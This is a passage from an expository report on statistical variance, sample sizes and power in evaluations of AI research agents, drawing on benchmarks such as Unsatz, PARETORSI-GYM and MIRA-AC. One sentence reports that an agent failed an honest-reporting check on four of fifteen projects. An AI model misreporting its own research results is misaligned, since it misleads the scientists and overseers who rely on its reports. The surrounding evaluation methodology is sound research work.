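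Most of the spread on the galaxy task came from steps that a full recipe would have settled, such as how to prepare the images. Agents that received the full recipe got exactly the same average, 0.753, under all three time limits, and none of their completed runs failed. Agents that knew only how to load and call the model failed in 66 to 76 percent of completed runs, depending on the time limit. A research project without a recipe leaves many more such steps open.

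Runs can, however, agree on a wrong decision. On the astronomy questions, the specialist model is worse than the agent's own model, which would have answered about 97 percent correctly. The agent should have ignored the specialist, but 99.8 percent of runs used it, and the average accuracy was 69 percent. Repeating the run would almost always have produced the same mistake.

### When runs succeed or fail outright

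An average and a standard deviation describe the flight-delay scores well, but they describe all-or-nothing results as badly as they describe the two clusters in the earlier toy example. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the standard deviation is always √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate p, so it adds no information to the average. An evaluator only needs to report the number of successes and the number of attempts.

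Continuous scores can hide the same pattern. The galaxy task uses R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Suppose a configuration's five runs score 0.75, 0.75, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4. It matches the specialist model in two runs and fails badly in the other three, but a paper might report this as 0.06 ± 0.63, which suggests a mediocre, erratic agent. Wiedmann and colleagues therefore report the failure rate separately from the scores of runs that don't fail.

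Some runs produce no score. In the RNA task, 38 percent of runs ran out of time before submitting an answer, and 72 percent of configurations finished some of their five runs but not others. The 54 percent figure excludes this variation because it covers only completed runs.

Wiedmann and colleagues measure agreement on pass-or-fail outcomes with a formula from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). For each configuration, they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs that pass. The result is 1 if all runs pass or all fail, and 0 if exactly half pass. The average over configurations was 0.99 for the DNA task and 0.73 for the galaxy task. With few runs, the measure overstates consistency because small samples often split unevenly. A configuration that passes exactly half the time in the long run gets an average of 0.2 from five runs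 and 0.33 from three, rather than 0.

All-or-nothing outcomes are common in machine-learning research tasks. To collect training data for smaller models, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, automatically generated 555 small research tasks and had GPT-5 attempt each one up to 256 times. GPT-5 consistently improved on the starting code in 175 tasks. In 185 tasks, a third of the total, it improved the code in some runs but not in others. It never improved the code in the remaining 195, and in 72 of those it never produced a valid solution. These categories don't show how mixed the results were, since a task with one success in 256 attempts and a task with 200 both count as improved in some runs. But for any task in the mixed group, a single run could have shown either an improvement or none.

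### Whether more capable models are more consistent

Run-to-run variance may not disappear as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and Wiedmann and colleagues summarize their main result as showing that gains in capability do not automatically bring gains in reliability.

The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is 0.09 at a success rate of 10 percent, rises to 0.25 at 50 percent, and falls back to 0.09 at 90 percent. A better model is therefore more consistent on tasks that its predecessor could usually do, but less consistent on tasks that its predecessor nearly always failed. Open-ended research problems are often of the second kind.

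*Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, has 80 problems, called worlds, which an agent either solves or doesn't. DeepSeek and Gemini, the two cheapest agents to run, attempted all 80 worlds three times each. GPT and Claude, the two leading agents, attempted 20 of them three times each. The average variance between an agent's three attempts at a world was 0.054 for the cheaper agents and 0.125 for the leading ones, whose success rates were near one half. Three pass-or-fail results have a variance of 1/3 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, so the attempts disagreed in about 16 percent of cases for the cheaper agents and 38 percent for the leading ones. The two groups didn't attempt the same worlds, which may account for some of the difference.

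Continuous scores follow no such rule. Wiedmann and colleagues found that configurations with higher average scores varied less, as one would expect when many runs approach the specialist model's score and few exceed it. In the flight-delay experiments, where scores had room to rise, the larger model scored higher but varied about as much as the smaller one. The intervals that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report for the larger model's gains imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.010 to 0.012 with each scaffold. The larger model produced a usable, rule-abiding program in 144 of 156 runs, compared with 150 of 156 for the smaller model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

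The spread may depend more on the kind of improvement than on the model. In *Automating ML for Science*, the agent made a large engineering gain on a benchmark of Mars images in all four runs, mainly by switching to a stronger image model. Results are consistent when a good idea is obvious, because every run finds it. If newer models reliably find more of these ideas, their results should become more consistent on today's problems, but evaluators will then move on to problems where results still vary. None of these studies tests this directly by running several generations of one model on the same research task.

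### Longer projects and the usual three runs

Most benchmarks of longer research tasks repeat each configuration about three times, if at all, and they report spread in ways that are hard to compare.

In *PARETORSI-GYM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents improve small language models by choosing their training data. Over five rounds, an agent searches a public collection for datasets, selects examples, trains the model and studies the results in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and coding. The final model is tested on a separate set of questions. Two of the three agents ran with three seeds. On one base model, the standard deviations were mostly between 1 and 3 percentage points, but Codex's coding score had a standard deviation of 6.9 points. For comparison, the average gain over all subjects and base models was 2.3 points for Claude Code and 0.6 for Codex. Wang and colleagues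 call the repeats training seeds, so it is unclear whether the agent chose new data each time or they repeated only the training. If they repeated only the training, the full run-to-run spread would be larger.

They also measured how much the agents' choice of datasets varied. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of datasets used in both by the number used in either. This overlap was 0.24 for two runs of the same agent and 0.07 for runs of different agents, so each agent had recognizable preferences but still used mostly different datasets from run to run. Few other studies measure the spread in what agents choose to work with separately from the spread in final scores.

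An average over three seeds can also hide the fact that the repeats were not independent. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues tested two sizes of model, each before and after additional training, under the same three seeds. All four models scored between 1.58 and 1.75 under the first seed, between 0.55 and 0.64 under the second, and between 0.85 and 0.98 under the third. The standard deviations, 0.40 to 0.51, therefore mostly reflect something that changed for every model at once. The effect of the training is easier to judge by comparing scores within each seed. Training raised the larger model's score under all three seeds, by 0.01 to 0.06, and changed the smaller model's by 0.17, −0.08 and almost exactly 0. The standard deviations were calculated by dividing the sum of squared distances from the mean by three. Dividing by two, which is more usual for three runs, would make them 22 percent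 larger.

Other papers combine run-to-run variation with differences between tasks. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all. An automated reviewer scored the papers from 0 to 10. The standard deviation across each agent's 39 papers was between 0.70 and 0.85, which reflects differences between topics as well as between runs. The automated reviewer was also less sensitive to quality than human reviewers. On 200 human-written papers from a leading conference, its average scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by 0.25, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers.

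The choice of runs can also make the spread look too small. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimization problems, estimates spread from three complete runs of one configuration, including the run most similar to the results in the main table. Selecting a run for being typical makes the sample look more uniform than three random runs would. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings about AI, used three runs per task and reports that they varied substantially. Its best agent scored 46.7 out of 100 on average.

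In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents some of the most realistic projects so far. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Each agent attempted each project once, taking about 14 hours on average. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an analysis of the same papers, explains that an AI judge graded each paper four times and the benchmark combined the verdicts. Repeated grading reduces noise from the judge but doesn't show whether a second attempt at the project would have gone differently. For example, GPT-6 Astra passed the check for honest reporting on 11 of 15 projects. Its four failures could be due to the difficulty of those projects or to chance.

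The table compares these studies with others from earlier sections.

| Study | Tasks | Runs per configuration and task | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | 1 | 52 (3 in the first study) | Median standard deviation of 0.0107 AUC |
| Cai and colleagues, data collection | 555 | Up to 256 | Mixed outcomes on a third of tasks |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 54 percent of variance from repetition |
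| Jaffe and Sherburn | 8 | 6 for the best model, on 7 tasks | Interval from 1.15 to 4.37 around a multiplier of 2.3 |
| *Automating ML for Science* | 6 repeated | 4 | Larger for gains from insight |
| *Unsatz* | 80 | 3 for two agents | Variance of 0.054 between attempts |
| Xu and colleagues | 36 | 3 | Average and best of three |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 base models, 5 subjects each | 3 for two agents, 1 for the third | Standard deviations of 0.7 to 6.9 points on one base model |
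| Zhang and colleagues | 13 topics | 3 | Standard deviations of 0.70 to 0.85, topics included |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 | 5 runs in total, including pilots | None |
| Lee and colleagues | 15 | 1 | None |

Estimates of the spread are most precise where runs are short and cheap. If scores follow a bell curve, 52 runs place the standard deviation between 16 percent below and 24 percent above the estimate, a far narrower range than the one given earlier for three repeats. The flight-delay runs cost between about $0.45 and $11 each at list prices. Cai and colleagues ran GPT-5 hundreds of times per task, but they used small, automatically generated problems and sorted the attempts mainly by whether the score improved.

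There is not even a rough estimate of the spread for projects that take several days. Kirgis and colleagues' five runs covered two research questions and more than one model and scaffold, and Safdar and Saadeldin followed a single ten-week run. The flight-delay result can't supply an estimate, because a longer project could have more or less spread. An agent with several days has time to repair failed jobs and repeat noisy measurements, which would make results more similar across runs, but it also has time to build a whole project on an early choice of direction, which would make them differ more.

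## How many runs a comparison of two agents needs

An evaluator with even a rough estimate of the run-to-run standard deviation can calculate in advance how many runs a comparison needs. Statisticians call this a power analysis.

### The sample-size formula

Suppose two agents' scores have the same standard deviation, sd, but different true averages. After n runs of each agent, the difference between the observed averages has a standard error of sd × √(2/n). If the true averages were equal, this difference would land more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in 5 percent of studies, so researchers usually call a difference beyond that point statistically significant.

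For 80 percent power, 80 percent of a study's possible results must fall beyond the same point. In a bell curve, 80 percent of results lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the center. The center, which is the true gap, must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 × sd × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of runs per arm:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × sd² / gap² ≈ 16 × sd² / gap²

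This equals 16/d², where d is the effect size (the gap divided by the standard deviation). The table applies this formula to the HumanEval-like task from the first section, where the standard deviation was 10 points and each run took ten hours.

| Effect size | Gap in points | Runs per arm | Machine hours for both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 64 | 1,280 |
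| 0.25 | 2.5 | 256 | 5,120 |

The factor of 2 is there because both agents' averages are uncertain. An evaluator who compares one agent with a fixed number, such as the score of the starting code, can drop the factor and needs half as many runs of that agent, and none of a second. The 1.96 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Lowering the rate to 1 percent raises it to 2.58 and requires about 50 percent more runs. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, and 90 percent power would raise it to 1.28 and require about a third more runs. The standard deviation and the gap have the largest effect because they are squared.

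The 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to one comparison. Six agents form 15 pairs, and testing every pair at that level gives a much higher chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent equally among the 15 tests keeps that chance to at most 5 percent, but it raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.94 and increases the number of runs needed per arm by about 80 percent.

### Checks against published figures

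Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on their 500-problem benchmark takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. The formula gives both figures when the standard deviation is 1.5 points, within the range they measured: 16 × 1.5² / 2² = 9, and 16 × 1.5² / 1² = 36. Each run covers all 500 problems, so 36 runs per arm would mean 36,000 attempts across both arms.

In the flight-delay experiments, the standard deviation on the smaller model was 0.0104, so detecting the larger model's gain of 0.0091 takes 21 runs per arm. The widest gap between two scaffolds was 0.0067 on the larger model, which takes 39 runs to detect, and 0.0039 on the smaller one, which takes 113. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that choosing the widest gaps after seeing the data exaggerates them. Chance tends to inflate the widest of several observed gaps, so the true differences are probably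 smaller and would take more runs to confirm. They recommend basing the calculation on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

An evaluator can also solve the formula for the gap to find the smallest difference a finished study could reliably have detected. With 52 runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.0104, that difference is 0.0057. The study was therefore too small to reliably detect a difference of 0.0039 between scaffolds, and its failure to separate them is not evidence that they are equally good. Jarmak warns against calculating a finished study's power from the gap it observed, which is circular because the smaller the observed gap, the lower the calculated power.

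Testing whether a larger model helps one scaffold more than another requires four averages, and the number of runs needed in each arm doubles to 32 × sd² / gap². The pi scaffold gained 0.0097 more from the larger model than OpenCode did. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 37 runs per arm, which the study had, and the observed difference was 3.3 standard errors. On the 2007 flights, where all the gains shrank, pi's extra gain was no longer distinguishable from chance.

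### How often the weaker agent wins

Many teams only want to know which agent to pick. The relevant probability for them is the chance that the weaker agent gets the higher average, which happens when the observed difference falls below zero. With n runs per arm, that chance is

Φ(−d√(n/2)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

| Effect size | 1 run per arm | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs |
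|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 24% | 11% | 1.3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 27% | 13% | 2.6% |
| 0.25 | 43% | 38% | 29% | 17% |

This formula fits the flight-delay data well. The larger model's gain was 0.87 standard deviations, so the formula predicts that the smaller model wins 27 percent of single-run comparisons. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka observed 28 percent. The formula also reproduces their results for comparisons of three runs. It gives 28 percent for the most different pair of scaffolds on one model and 44 percent for the most similar pair, the same as the lowest and highest figures they found.

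Picking the better agent takes fewer runs than proving that it is better. A 95 percent chance that the better agent scores higher on average requires about 5.4/d² runs per arm, a third of the number in the sample-size formula. For an effect size d of 0.5, that is 22 runs per arm instead of 64.

When two agents are nearly equal, a team will often pick the worse one but lose little by it. If the team runs each agent three times and always picks the one with the higher average, its expected loss is at most 0.14 standard deviations, whatever the true gap is. Three runs of each agent may therefore be enough for a team choosing a tool, but a paper that claims one agent is better than another needs many more.

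### What three runs per arm can detect

The sample-size formula assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation, but the evaluator usually estimates it from the same few runs. The t-test compensates by requiring a larger difference. With three runs per arm, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.78 estimated standard errors. For 80 percent power, the true gap must then be about 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the 2.3 the formula gives.

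Few of the differences between agents described so far come close to that. If one agent is better by one standard deviation, a study with three runs per arm detects the difference about 16 percent of the time. The adjustment matters less in larger studies. At an effect size of 2, the t-test requires six runs per arm instead of the four in the table, but at 0.5 both methods give 64.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. Suppose the true gap between two agents is 0.5 standard deviations and each agent has five runs. Even if the evaluator knows the standard deviation, the observed gap must exceed 1.24 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Any significant gap in the right direction is therefore at least about 2.5 times the true gap. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published gaps will be too large on average.

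With only a few runs, reporting the spread without claiming precision is safer. *ORAgentBench* describes the standard deviations from its three repeated runs as descriptive estimates and gives no confidence intervals. The largest was 6.5 percentage points, for the pass rate on easy tasks. A t-based 95 percent confidence interval for the mean pass rate on those tasks would be the mean plus or minus 16 points.

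### When a few runs happen to agree

A small sample of runs gives a poor estimate of how much scores vary, and the estimate is more often too low than too high. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of three runs falls below the true value 63 percent of the time and below half of it 22 percent of the time. An evaluator who puts half the true value into the sample-size formula will plan a quarter of the runs needed.

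Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how intervals change as runs accumulate, using *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The robots have to move, push objects or reach targets without breaking safety limits. These programs are not research agents, but the simulator is fast enough to allow many repeats. Tomilin and colleagues trained each of eight learning methods on eight tasks, with 20 seeds per task, for a total of 1,280 training runs.

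In the robot study, half the width of the 95 percent interval, as a percentage of the average score, fell across tasks from about 90 percent with two runs to 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five, then narrowed slowly. The steep early fall probably comes more from the t-test's multiplier than from the robots, since the multiplier is 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three and 2.8 for five, and changes little after that. A slower decline doesn't mean the sample is large enough, because a margin of 22 percent is too wide to compare methods that differ by 10 percent.

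On two tasks, one with a robot arm and one with a block to push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to have similar scores, but the next 17 varied more. As Tomilin and colleagues note, an evaluator who stopped at three could not have known from the narrow interval that it was misleading. If scores followed a bell curve, a single set of three runs would produce this result only 3 or 4 percent of the time, so rare, very different outcomes are a more likely explanation. Consistent with this, Tomilin and colleagues report that on the hardest tasks the program occasionally fails to learn anything useful, and that intervals on those tasks are still about 30 percent with 20 seeds.

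In the extreme case, every run gets the same score, as when ByteDance's Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs of an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench*. The standard deviation is then zero, so the sample-size formula absurdly requires no runs. *SaaS-Bench* takes the scores as a sign that the model always fails in the same way. That may be right, but three identical results are weak evidence for it. Even if the model did something different in 60 percent of its runs, there would be a 6 percent chance that none of the three runs showed it.

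One solution is a larger pilot. A 2018 study of reinforcement learning by Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, which Jarmak cites, recommended at least 20 pilot runs. Even with 20 runs, the true standard deviation could be up to 24 percent lower or 46 percent higher than the estimate, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.1 times the calculated number.

### Scores that do not follow a bell curve

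The formula assumes that average scores follow a bell curve, but individual scores don't have to. Averages of many runs usually follow one even when the individual scores are lopsided, so the formula is fairly safe when it gives 64 runs per arm and least reliable when it gives only four.

Scores that form two clusters cause the most trouble in the pilot. In the earlier toy example, with 100 steps per run, 42 percent of three-run pilots miss the lower cluster and show a spread of about 2 points instead of the true 8.9. An evaluator who relied on such a pilot would plan 3 runs per arm to detect a 5-point gap, when the comparison needs 51.

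For pass-or-fail results, the success rates alone determine the spread. If the two agents succeed with probabilities p and q, the number of runs per arm is

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84 before rounding. Telling a 60 percent success rate from a 50 percent one takes about 385 runs per arm. Confirming that the smaller flight-delay model really produces usable, rule-abiding programs more often (96 percent of runs against 92) would take more than 570 runs of each model, although 21 are enough to detect the difference in average score.

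With very few pass-or-fail runs, no outcome can be convincing. Suppose one agent succeeds in all three runs and the other fails in all three. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those are this one-sided. Given three successes among the six runs, equally good agents would therefore produce a split this extreme 10 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent limit. With four runs per agent, a perfect split would occur about 3 percent of the time.

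### Remedies from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced the same problem between 2018 and 2021. According to Jarmak, Henderson and colleagues showed in a paper posted in 2017 and published in 2018 that two sets of five seeds from one algorithm could look like results from two different algorithms. Papers often left out how their authors had chosen seeds, tasks and checkpoints, so a lucky fluctuation could be mistaken for a new record. Colas and colleagues then applied power analysis to the field. One of their tests, with five runs per arm, found a significant difference between two samples of the same program. By 2021, according to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the recommended practice was to report intervals and robust averages, which are less sensitive to extreme scores.

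In 2018, Reimers and Gurevych demonstrated a related error in language research. They compared one score from each of two identical systems, using a test that should find a significant difference in 5 percent of cases, and it found one in up to 26 percent. The two systems did perform differently once trained, but because of chance in training, not the method. Similarly, a million test flights can establish that one delivered program beats another, but they don't increase n, the number of independent runs of the agent.

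The bootstrap is a common way to calculate intervals without assuming a bell curve. A program draws a new sample from the observed scores, allowing repeats, and calculates its average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the averages form the interval. The method works well with about 50 runs per arm, as in the flight-delay experiments.

The percentile bootstrap fails badly with three runs. It redraws three scores from the original three, with repeats allowed, and there are 27 equally likely ways to do this. One draws the lowest score all three times, and another draws the highest all three times. Each has a probability of 3.7 percent, more than the 2.5 percent that a 95 percent interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetric around the true average, all three runs land on the same side of it a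 quarter of the time, so the interval misses the true average 25 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

Larger samples reduce the error but don't eliminate it immediately. Colas and colleagues found that bootstrap comparisons with fewer than ten runs had a false-alarm rate of about 10 percent instead of 5. Welch's t-test, which allows the two arms to have different spreads, came closer to 5 percent but still exceeded it in small samples. It also made errors when scores fell into two clusters. Colas and colleagues suggested compensating with a stricter threshold. Drawing more bootstrap samples would not help, because none of them can include an outcome that the original runs missed.

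Robust averages address a different problem, which is that one freak result can decide a comparison. The interquartile mean, for example, discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes sense if the freak result came from a crashed server. But if the agent itself causes the bad runs, discarding them changes what the evaluator is measuring. In the toy example, the agent chooses the worse direction in a quarter of its runs, and those runs score about 40. They make up nearly all of the lowest quarter that the interquartile mean discards, so it comes out near 60, although the true average is 55. The agent then looks about as good as one that always chooses the better direction.

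### A comparison of two models with people in the loop

The same statistics apply when people work with the agents. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organization that independently evaluates AI systems, describes its pilot, which randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a model fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

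Each observation here is one person's attempt with one model, so the spread includes differences in skill between people as well as the model's randomness. Having each person use both models would cancel those differences, but people would know the task the second time. Random assignment prevents skill from systematically favoring either model, though in a small study one group can still be stronger by chance. Giving everyone the same task removes the variation between tasks, but the result applies only to that task.

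Suppose each participant's time to reach a given result typically differs from the average by a factor of 1.65. Speed-ups multiply, so the calculation uses logarithms. On the log scale, the standard deviation is 0.5 and a speed-up of 1.8 is a difference of 0.59, so the formula gives 12 participants per model. If times typically differ by a factor of 2.2, the number rises to 30. Detecting a speed-up of 1.2 would take about 120 participants per model, even with the smaller spread.

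Measuring the speed-up in hours adds uncertainty. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's final result at 4.4 hours, so an error in that result would change the 4.4-hour figure. If the Fable 5 group's progress was slow around that time, a small change in the Opus 4.6 result could shift the figure by an hour or more. METR presents the study as a trial of the method, and a pilot can supply the estimate of spread that a full study needs for its power analysis.

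## Detecting differences in prioritization quality

Two agents can earn the same average score even though one chooses research directions better. Detecting this difference takes more runs than detecting a difference in overall performance, because the choice of direction is only one of the things that determine a final score.

### How final scores dilute a choice

Suppose two agents carry out work equally well, and every project offers one good direction and one poor one. Agent A picks the good direction in 60 percent of its runs and agent B in 50 percent. Runs in the good direction score one run-to-run standard deviation higher on average. Agent A's average is only 0.1 standard deviations above agent B's, because A picks the good direction in one more run out of every ten. The sample-size formula, 16 divided by the square of the effect size, gives 1,600 runs per agent to detect this difference.

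An evaluator needs far fewer runs if they record which direction each run took and ignore the final score. The gap is still 0.1, but a yes-or-no choice near 55 percent has a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, while the final score has a variance of 1 in these units. The formula now gives 16 × 0.2475 / 0.1² = 396 runs per arm instead of 1,600. (The slightly more exact formula for pass-or-fail results gave 385.) The other 1,204 runs only average out the effects of crashed jobs, lucky tuning and noisy measurements, which are unrelated to the choice.

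The number of runs needed with final scores equals the number needed with scored choices, divided by the share of the final score's variance that comes from the choice. That share depends on how much a good direction is worth:

| Value of the good direction, in run-to-run standard deviations | Share of variance from the choice | Runs per arm using final scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 25,600 |
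| 0.5 | 6% | 6,400 |
| 1 | 25% | 1,600 |
| 1.5 | 56% | 711 |
| 2 | 99% | 400 |

Dilution is therefore mild when one early choice determines almost the entire outcome. In the earlier toy example with 100 steps after the choice, the choice accounted for 95 percent of the variance, so one could infer the chosen direction almost perfectly from the final score. Dilution is severe when a project has many choices of modest value or when execution is unreliable.

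With 52 runs per arm, the flight-delay experiments could reliably detect a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations. If the better method improved results by one standard deviation, one agent would have to choose it about 55 percentage points more often than another to produce a gap that large.

A shared executor, like the Coder in *TasteVal*, doesn't remove this dilution, because the executor's own luck still enters every final score.

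### Twenty decisions from one run

A long run contains many decisions about what to test, continue or drop, but these decisions are not independent. An agent that misreads an early result, or keeps building on its latest success, will make a series of related mistakes. If a comparison needs 396 independent decisions and an evaluator scores 20 in each run, 20 runs will therefore be too few.

Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two decisions from the same run. It is 0 if one decision's score says nothing about another's, and 1 if all decisions in a run get the same score. The average of m independent scores has a variance of s²/m, where s² is the variance of a single score. With correlation, the variance becomes

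(s²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the number of observations needed. With 20 decisions per run and ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the evaluator needs 396 × 6.7 / 20, or about 133 runs per arm. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95 and the evaluator needs about 39 runs per arm. Both values of ρ are hypothetical. The table gives the runs needed per arm for other cases.

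| Decisions scored per run | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 396 | 396 | 396 |
| 5 | 79 | 95 | 174 |
| 20 | 20 | 39 | 133 |
| 100 | 4 | 24 | 122 |

Scoring more decisions per run soon does little to reduce the number of runs needed, which can't fall below 396 × ρ. That minimum is about 119 runs when ρ is 0.3 and 20 when ρ is 0.05.

An analysis that ignores the correlation produces extra false alarms. With 20 decisions per run and ρ = 0.3, the true standard error is about 2.6 times (√6.7) the one the evaluator calculates, so a test meant to have a 5 percent false-alarm rate has one of about 45 percent. Even with ρ = 0.05, the rate is about 16 percent.

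The evaluator can estimate ρ from a pilot by splitting the variance of the decision scores into between-run and within-run parts, much as Wiedmann and colleagues split the variance of final scores, and dividing the between-run part by the total. A pilot of three runs gives a poor estimate of ρ, even if each run contains hundreds of decisions, because the between-run variance is estimated from only three runs.

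### Errors in the scores

Judges make mistakes when they score decisions. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between decisions. If the reliability is 0.5, half the variance is judging error, so the total variance is twice what it would be with a perfect judge. The true gap between the agents is the same, so the number of runs needed doubles, from 396 to 792 with one scored choice per run.

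For yes-or-no verdicts, judging errors shrink the observed gap instead of widening the spread, but the effect on sample size is similar. If a judge is wrong 15 percent of the time, whether the correct verdict is yes or no, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7, and the evaluator again needs about twice as many runs. With a 25 percent error rate, the evaluator needs four times as many.

When each run has several decisions, the number of runs needed depends on whether the judge's errors are independent. With 20 decisions per run, ρ = 0.3 and a reliability of 0.5 for each score, independent errors mostly average out, and the evaluator needs about 152 runs instead of the 133 needed with a perfect judge. But a judge who misunderstands the project may mark every decision in a run too high or too low by the same amount. In that case the evaluator needs about 529 runs, more than with a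 perfect judge and only one decision per run.

The usual way to estimate reliability is to have two judges score the same decisions separately and calculate the correlation between their scores. If the judges are two copies of one language model, they may share misunderstandings, which would make the estimate too high.

### A judge's verdicts on 400 pairs of runs

*Learning What to Investigate Next* includes an unusually large comparison of research decisions. Its system, MIRA, has an outer loop that writes a work order for each investigation, giving the objective, approach and criteria for success. A fresh agent, the executor, carries out the order. The researchers, most of them at Meta, created a second version, MIRA-AC, by training the outer loop's language model to choose better investigations. They left the executor unchanged. Both versions get feedback from a proxy score during a project.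 A hidden evaluation then gives the final submission a gold score.

The comparison between one trained version and untrained MIRA used 400 matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair were on the same problem, so differences in difficulty cancel out. There were 100 pairs in each of four environments: Symbolic Regression (finding equations that fit data), Physics Discovery (inferring physical laws from simulated experiments), HillClimbBench-CPU (improving small neural networks), and BNLearn (working out which variables affect which others).

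GPT-5.5 judged each pair in two passes. In the first, it received the work orders, the executor's reports and the proxy scores, but not the gold scores or which version was which, and recorded how each side had responded to the evidence. In the second, it also received the gold scores and decided which side's outer loop had contributed more to its own result. It favored MIRA-AC in 203 pairs and untrained MIRA in 131, with 66 tied or unclear. If each version were equally likely to win a clear verdict, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 10,000 repeats of the study. The 334 clear verdicts are enough to reliably detect a true split of about 58 to 42.

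But the judge gave these verdicts after learning the results, and the verdicts closely follow them. In the first three environments combined, MIRA-AC had the higher gold score in 178 pairs and untrained MIRA in 103, while the judge credited MIRA-AC in 178 pairs and untrained MIRA in 109. In BNLearn, where many runs reached the maximum score, the judge credited MIRA-AC in 25 pairs, untrained MIRA in 22 and neither in 53. A judge who only named the winner of each pair would have produced nearly the same totals. The matching totals don't prove that the judge did this, but they mean that the headline figure adds little to the final scores.

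The judge also labeled specific behaviors, and these labels are more informative about how the two versions differ. The table gives the number of runs, out of 400 per version, in which the judge found each behavior at least once and attributed it at least partly to the outer loop.

| Behavior | MIRA-AC | Untrained MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its explanation or the form of its solution | 185 | 148 |
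| Ran a test that distinguished competing ideas | 112 | 67 |
| Made a well-supported decision to continue or stop | 53 | 29 |
| Checked whether an improvement held under other conditions | 28 | 10 |
| Repeated minor variants of an unproductive idea | 75 | 134 |

Counting each run once avoids the design effect, because ten repetitions of a behavior in one run count as one observation. With 400 runs per version, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in a behavior found in half of all runs, or about 4 points in one found in 5 percent. All five differences are larger than chance would usually produce. But the judge assigned these labels in the second pass, so knowledge of the results could have influenced the labels too.

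The trained version had more chances to show good or bad judgment, which may explain part of the difference. MIRA's control program can force a run to continue after an incomplete step, and in Symbolic Regression it did so in 57 MIRA-AC runs but only 17 untrained runs.

The pass-or-fail results were much less sensitive. Out of 100 problems in each set, the number solved rose from 50 to 63 in Symbolic Regression, from 8 to 10 in Physics Discovery and from 76 to 84 in BNLearn. When the success rate is near 50 percent, 100 runs per arm can reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. A finer final score recovered much of the lost information. In Physics Discovery, MIRA-AC had the higher gold score in 65 pairs and untrained MIRA in 26, mainly because MIRA-AC more often recovered part of the physical law. Evaluators can therefore use fewer runs if they grade final results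 more finely, even without scoring decisions.

All 400 pairs used the same trained model, so they give a precise measurement of that model but little information about how much results vary between training runs. A version trained only on BNLearn solved 48 BNLearn problems, while untrained MIRA solved 76. Different training data may explain this, but a single training run of each kind isn't enough to separate the effect of the data from chance.

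The longest projects in the same work had the fewest runs. MIRA was compared with two alternatives in 24-hour campaigns on one neural-network design, and with one alternative in 48-hour campaigns on another. Each system made one attempt per project, and MIRA got the best result both times. Scoring every decision in those campaigns could show how the attempts differed, but not whether two attempts by the same system would have differed just as much.

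### Twelve measures of how agents search

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam et al., 2026) compared six research agents that shared the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and program for running experiments, but each used its own strategy to decide what to try next. Each agent attempted each of the benchmark's 18 machine-learning tasks three times, for a total of 324 runs. Each run had 100 steps, and each step tested one version of the code.

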